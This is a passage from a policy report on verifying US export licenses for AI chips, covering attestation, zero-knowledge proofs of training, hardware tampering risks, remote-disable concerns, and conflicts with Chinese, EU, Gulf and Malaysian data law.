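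How well this protects the licensee depends on how much information leaves the building, and what it reveals. The 800-billion-parameter model occupies 1.6 terabytes, and a thousand yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, come to 125 bytes, so nobody could steal the model this way. But an encryption key can be as short as 256 bits, and a dishonest inspector could learn it from 256 tests, each written so that its answer depends on a different bit of the key. Both sides should therefore agree on the test program in advance, and the cluster should take the same time to answer whatever the result, since response time can also reveal information.

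This approach requires less of the licensee's hardware, which makes it suitable for chips already in use. But it can test only declared runs, so BIS still needs compute accounting to find undeclared ones.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. To prove how it trained a model, a developer would first publish a short code that commits it to particular weights and training data. It would then express every step of the training as equations and calculate a proof that the steps lead from the committed data to the committed weights. An inspector could check the proof on a laptop without seeing the data or the weights.

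This has a big advantage over attestation. The inspector has to trust mathematics but not the licensee's hardware, so an operator would gain nothing even by opening up all its chips. But the method requires an enormous amount of extra computation.

- **Running a model.** In *zkPyTorch* (2025), Xie, Lu and colleagues needed about 150 seconds per token to prove the output of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. An H100 can generate such a token in about 5 milliseconds, so the proof took roughly 30,000 times as long. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they calculated the proof on an ordinary processor.
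- **Training a model.** In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds.

At 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the first chapter is 40,000 times larger. Researchers have recently made such proofs much faster, but proving a whole frontier run is still far from practical. A developer could perhaps prove a few steps that an inspector picks at random. Even if proofs took little compute, they would cover only declared runs, as a neutral cluster would.

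### Can a licensee defeat its own chips?

Attestation was designed partly to protect customers from dishonest administrators, but a licensee that wants to cheat has physical possession of the chips, and engineers and time to attack them. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed in October 2025 that physical access to a server can defeat some confidential-computing protections on Intel and AMD processors and undermine the attestation of Nvidia chips that depend on those protections. A valid signature therefore shouldn't count as conclusive proof of compliance with a license.

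However, attacking one chip is not enough to hide a frontier training run. If each chip has its own key and counter, the licensee has to falsify thousands of reports every day, and the random inspections described in the previous chapter could expose the altered chips. Nvidia could also revoke the certificate of any chip whose key had leaked.

This reply works only if an attack has to be repeated on every chip and leaves marks. An attack that used a firmware flaw to alter all the counters through software would meet neither condition. Baker and colleagues also warn that an untrusted supplier could build a weakness into the chip before it leaves the factory. If the supplier were American, the licensee and its government would worry about this more than BIS would.

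### Trade secrets

Verification can reveal sensitive information about a company's business even if the verifier never sees a prompt. NVIDIA tells users of its attestation service that it collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each chip. If the reports also included daily operation counts, the verifier could see when a developer started a large training run and estimate when its next model would be ready. A company in the Gulf or India may be especially reluctant to share this with a US agency or an American chip supplier.

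O'Gara and colleagues regard privacy as an unsolved design problem and warn that badly designed mechanisms could leak intellectual property. The simplest remedy is to report less. BIS doesn't need a developer's exact total, such as 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, if a device it trusts can confirm that the total is below 10^26. It also doesn't need daily counts if monthly ones would reveal a violation in time.

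But summaries are harder to investigate. If BIS receives a single "below the limit" result for 100,000 chips and suspects an error, it has no detailed figures to examine. The licensee could keep encrypted detailed records and open them only after an agreed trigger, such as a report that fails.

### Could someone use the mechanism to disable chips?

Foreign buyers worry that a device that checks chips could also switch them off. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies that there are any.

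Some proposals would give the issuer of licenses or updates the power to disable chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital license. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could be required to install an update regularly, for example every three months, and to block the chip if they don't. Whoever signs the updates could stop an entire country's AI services by withholding one. A criminal who stole the signing key could perhaps do the same.

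Designers can reduce this danger by separating measurement from enforcement. A chip that only signs reports can't shut itself down, and BIS can respond to a violation by stopping future shipments. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties be required to approve enforcement if it is necessary. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. They also consider a list of permitted workloads that no later update could block, which might reassure a hospital that depends on the chips.

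Pure measurement can also cause harm. Confidential workloads receive secrets only after a successful attestation, so they can't start if the verification service fails. Intel warns that its service returns an error whenever Nvidia's is unavailable. If a license made attestation compulsory, an outage in the United States could stop new jobs in Malaysia. The license should allow a grace period, and the importing country could run a second verifier with its own copy of the reference values.

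### What someone would have to build

A first version of attestation for a training restriction needs a signed operation counter in each chip, a signed record of which chips are connected, and a verifier that BIS can run without relying on Nvidia. The parts, such as protected keys and encrypted connections, already exist in some form. Workload certificates also need software that can recognize training despite attempts to hide it. A determined licensee could defeat all of these measures until someone develops much better protection against tampering.

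Published estimates of how long this would take are rough. The House version of the Chip Security Act would allow one year for location checks, which is realistic for newer chips because Nvidia already has the software. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than two years, from the previous chapter, applies to only one kind of add-on device. Petrie and colleagues expect the key components of their design within "the coming years" and urge governments to start funding the work immediately. Baker and colleagues give no date and say progress depends on investment, pilot programs and tests by people paid to break the devices.

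These estimates mostly cover development, and deployment would take longer. A manufacturer can add some features to existing chips through firmware, but a new counter or enclosure needs a new product. If BIS required such hardware for chips shipped from 2029, and operators kept their older chips for five years, some licensees would still have chips without it in 2033. In the meantime, BIS could ask operators to enroll every chip in an identity and location system, let customers who only run models use approved programs, and send inspectors to examine the remaining chips.

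## What happens when the importing country's law forbids the reports a license requires?

US export rules make no exception for a data center operator whose own country's law forbids the reports its license requires. The operator has to get permission, break one of the two sets of rules, or go without American chips. Many governments also claim data sovereignty, the right to decide who may have access to data held in their territory, and object to companies reporting directly to the US government.

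The laws of most importing countries mainly protect people's names and customers' secrets, so they generally permit reports about chips. In China, however, almost any report to a US enforcement agency needs the government's approval.

### What the reports reveal

A report can cause legal trouble if it contains personal data (information about an identifiable person), reveals a trade secret, or includes information the government considers sensitive.

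| Information | Who asks for it | Personal data? | Trade secret? | Sensitive to the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' identity and ownership | The rules of January and November 2026 | Names of owners and contacts; usually not company names | Often, since competitors want customer lists | If customers include the army or government agencies |
| Computing capacity per customer | The November rule, to apply its threshold | Rarely | Often | If it shows the capacity of national AI projects |
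| Location of chips | The proposed Chip Security Act; Nvidia's software | No | Rarely | Possibly, for large or government sites |
| Usage records | A training ban like the specimen clause | Logs with user accounts or internet addresses; not totals of chip-hours | Yes, if they show when a developer is training a model | For government work |

Some existing reports are fairly harmless because they contain nothing about what customers run on the chips. According to The National Law Review (2026), the monthly reports on chips for American-owned data centers in Malaysia and four other countries list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

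Checks on ownership are more intrusive. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) describes an earlier US proposal that would have required cloud providers to identify the "beneficial owner" of every account, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it. That person's identity is personal data, even if the customer is a company.

### China's ban on answering foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classifies it as a blocking statute, a law that stops people from complying with a foreign government's demands. It also binds multinationals with operations in China (Jones Day, *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data*,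 2021), so Nvidia's Chinese subsidiary would have to obey it.

The article clearly covers machine telemetry, such as readings of a chip's power use, because the law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021). Read literally, this definition also includes a one-line statement that a data center passed an inspection, so a report would still be covered if it left out names or gave only totals.

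It is less clear whether BIS is a law enforcement body, and the law doesn't define the term. BIS has agents who investigate export crimes, but its licensing officers do administrative work. The Chinese term can include administrative agencies that enforce regulations, so a cautious company would assume it covers BIS.

A data center could instead send its report to the American exporter, which would forward it to BIS. Article 36 doesn't mention giving data to private companies, but a Chinese regulator could easily see this as an indirect way of giving it to BIS. The law also restricts sending "important data" to anyone abroad. Chinese ministries and regions decide which data is important, and a list of government agencies' computing contracts might well qualify.

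A company that violates Article 36 risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious. A large data center could afford that, but in serious cases the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its permits, and they can fine the responsible managers personally.

China can also put pressure on operators elsewhere. Under rules from 2021, its commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries. A Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue in a Chinese court. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ministry vowed countermeasures if the United States enforced the November 2026 remote-access rule. An order forbidding compliance would be one option. A Malaysian operator with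 assets in China could then face penalties from China for complying with the rule or from the United States for breaking it.

### The summons to Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts. The regulator also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips.

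TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator summoned Nvidia under the Data Security Law and China's laws on cybersecurity and personal information, and told the company to submit supporting documents.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company accepted monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent but rejected controls built permanently into the hardware. It compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in the Clipper Chip that could let attackers tamper with it.

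The denial did not restore sales. By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Ten days later, 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had again said the H20 had no backdoor.

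In May 2026, Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Beijing had blocked sales of both the H20 and the H200, although Washington had approved them. President Trump said China wanted to develop its own chips. It is hard to know how much the security allegation mattered, because China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases regardless of any security concern, and the regulator's public statement included no technical proof.

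The allegation is still a warning for anyone drafting a license condition. The regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as one threat, while the Chip Security Act would require only a way to check a chip's location. Nvidia's argument about consent is also weaker now that the company requires many foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring software.

### European law

The European Union has separate rules for personal and other data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court or agency's order that a company disclose personal data can take effect only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* quotes the article.

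Article 48 allows some disclosures. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has issued guidelines on it. Under them, a company may be able to send data without a treaty if it has both another ground for the transfer and a legal basis for processing the data, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities*. A license condition may not count as an order under Article 48, since the operator accepts it in exchange for chips. But the ordinary GDPR rules on sending personal data abroad would still apply to an owner's name or a user's internet address, though not to the number of chips in a building.

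Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. It therefore covers machine telemetry only if another law protects it, for example as a trade secret. A data center's total chip count will seldom qualify for such protection, but a record showing that a named customer began using 20,000 chips in March probably will.

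Article 32 also allows exceptions without an international agreement. The foreign authority must make a specific decision and give reasons, and its legal system must require the decision to be proportionate. The provider must be able to take its objections to a court that can consider the interests protected by European law. An order about one suspected company could meet these conditions, but a monthly report on every customer would be less likely to because it isn't tied to any suspicion.

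Member states set the penalties under the Data Act, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so an operator should check the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up the proposed changes.

### The Gulf and Malaysia

The main data protection laws of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia cover only personal data, so other laws and private contracts matter more for machine telemetry.

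| Country | What the law restricts | Main exceptions | Telemetry without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The federal law of 2021 limits transfers of personal data abroad. The criminal code punishes people who reveal secrets entrusted to them through their work. | Adequate protection in the receiving country, consent or a contract with the person; for secrets, the owner's permission or a legal right to disclose | Outside the data protection law, but possibly a protected secret |
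| Saudi Arabia | The Personal Data Protection Law limits the purposes for which companies may send personal data abroad, and forbids transfers that harm national security. | An agreement to which Saudi Arabia is a party, the country's interests, or an obligation to the person | Outside this law; cloud regulations may protect customers' data |
| Malaysia | The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 limits transfers of personal data abroad. Courts can also enforce duties of confidence. | Comparable protection in the receiving country, consent, or a contract with the person | Outside the act, but often covered by the customer's contract |

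Some free zones in the Emirates have their own data protection laws. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, for instance, a company must consider whether a foreign authority's request for personal data is valid and proportionate before it complies.

In both Gulf countries, the government's position probably matters more than these provisions. G42 and Humain got their chips after negotiations between governments and accepted American reporting requirements. Their governments are unlikely to use privacy law to block reports they knew about. A private cloud company without government backing might get less help.

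### A Malaysian operator that may not answer

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor and rents 1,000 H100s to a firm registered in Singapore. The contract forbids the operator from revealing who the customer is, who owns it or how much it rents. The operator wants to buy 500 more chips, and the American exporter asks whether any customer has an owner in a restricted country. The answer matters because 1,000 H100s exceed the November rule's threshold.

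If the operator refuses to answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Even without that presumption, the exporter needs a license to ship to a Malaysian company, and an application that leaves out the largest customer is unlikely to be approved.

The contract may allow disclosures "required by law," but this exception might not cover answering the exporter's question, which is a private request that the operator can refuse if it is willing to lose the sale. A Malaysian court might also read "law" as Malaysian law. If the operator answers anyway, the customer could sue for breach of contract and confidence. Malaysia's data protection act would also restrict the answer if it named individual owners.

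The operator should therefore find out the minimum it has to disclose. If the exporter only has to keep records of the data center's ownership checks, the operator could describe those checks and state that no customer has an owner in a restricted country, without naming anyone. A cautious exporter might still insist on names, because it would have to defend the sale if the statement turned out to be false.

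Careful wording can't help if the firm's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The operator would then need a US license to keep renting out its 1,000 chips after the February 2027 deadline. It could ask the customer to agree to disclosure, end the contract if the terms allow it, or reduce the rental to 750 chips, which is just below the threshold. The smaller rental might not satisfy the exporter, which would still ask who the customer is.

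Real operators are in a similar position. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan says confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. He adds that colocation companies, which provide the building and power for tenants' equipment, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. One such tenant was Speedmatrix, which BIS blacklisted in November. It had brought its own servers and AI chips into a Malaysian data center, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

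### Four ways to reconcile the rules

An operator and BIS can avoid some of these conflicts by changing the contract, the content of the report, the person who checks it, or the law, but each of these changes gives the United States less assurance that the operator is complying with the license.

| Solution | Problem it removes | What the US side loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent clause | Most contract and trade-secret barriers | Information about customers who refuse |
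| Totals or yes-or-no answers | Most personal data and some trade secrets | The ability to trace a customer across data centers |
| Verifier in the importing country | The need to send detailed records abroad | Direct access to the evidence |
| Agreement between governments | Bans on answering foreign authorities | Speed and control over the investigation |

Operators can add consent clauses to new contracts that allow them to give specified information to the exporter and BIS. Nvidia could require its partners to include these clauses. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia already requires some customer information from its partners and limits their Chinese business to 49 percent of services.

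Existing contracts are harder to change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may have to amend their own contracts and get customers to amend contracts with the businesses those customers serve. The United States loses little assurance about customers that consent, but customers with something to hide may move to a data center that uses Chinese chips. A company's consent also doesn't replace the consent of the people named in its records, or the approval that Chinese law requires.

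An operator could report how much computing power companies from restricted countries use in total, or how many chip-hours each customer used, without naming the customer. This is enough for some purposes, such as confirming that a data center with 5,000 H100s could not have performed 10^26 FLOP in a year by itself, for which BIS doesn't need customers' names.

Without names, however, BIS can't tell when one company is renting from several operators. Suppose a developer rents 7,000 H100s from each of three unrelated operators for a year. Each operator reports about 61 million H100-hours, below the 70 million that a prohibited run would take, but together the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A registry in the importing country could give each customer a code that every operator must use in its reports. BIS could then add up each customer's hours without learning its name, though it would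 have to trust the registry to identify subsidiaries and front companies.

Totals also protect small customers better than large ones. If one developer rents 90 percent of a data center, the total reveals roughly what that developer is doing.

A local verifier, such as an auditor or government agency, could examine the full records inside the country and send BIS only its conclusion. The 1990s supercomputer safeguards included similar independent audits. This arrangement would suit European operators worried about trade secrets, although even a conclusion about a named customer can reveal something confidential. Chinese operators would still need approval to send the conclusion.

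Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said American authorities could "always check with the government" if they needed confirmation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). But his ministry can't yet confirm much. He told Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

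A planned Malaysian law would require data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, so operators can't count on it before the February deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also notes that nobody can work out a site's chip count from its electricity figures. At the power ratings Tom's Hardware gives, 7 megawatts could supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and the B200s together would do about 1.6 times as much arithmetic. A verifier would need serial numbers and access to the building.

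The United States would also depend on the verifier's willingness to find violations. Data centers and cloud services accounted for more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. People in the industry estimate that about half the country's data center capacity serves the Chinese market. A ministry that attracts this investment may be reluctant to report violations. BIS could reduce this risk by approving the auditors and sending its own officials to repeat some of the checks on site, if local law lets them see the records.

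A treaty between governments could meet the conditions in the GDPR and the Data Act, and Saudi law also recognizes international agreements as a ground for sending personal data abroad. Existing legal assistance treaties mostly cover evidence in criminal cases, so routine reports on chip use would probably need a new agreement. A draft Saudi law from April 2025 would go further by allowing agreements that place data in some of the kingdom's data centers under another country's law.

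The importing country has a reason to negotiate. For Malaysia and the other four countries that now need licenses, BIS considers how well each government coordinates with it on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the United States would give up some control, because the other government could delay an inquiry, narrow it or warn the company. The United States would also have to share information. Singapore said it "received limited information or assistance" from American authorities when it investigated Megaspeed, the parent company of Speedmatrix, in 2025.

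A data center in China has no safe legal basis for making these reports without official approval. The Chinese government would lose little by withholding that approval while it is also discouraging companies from buying the chips.
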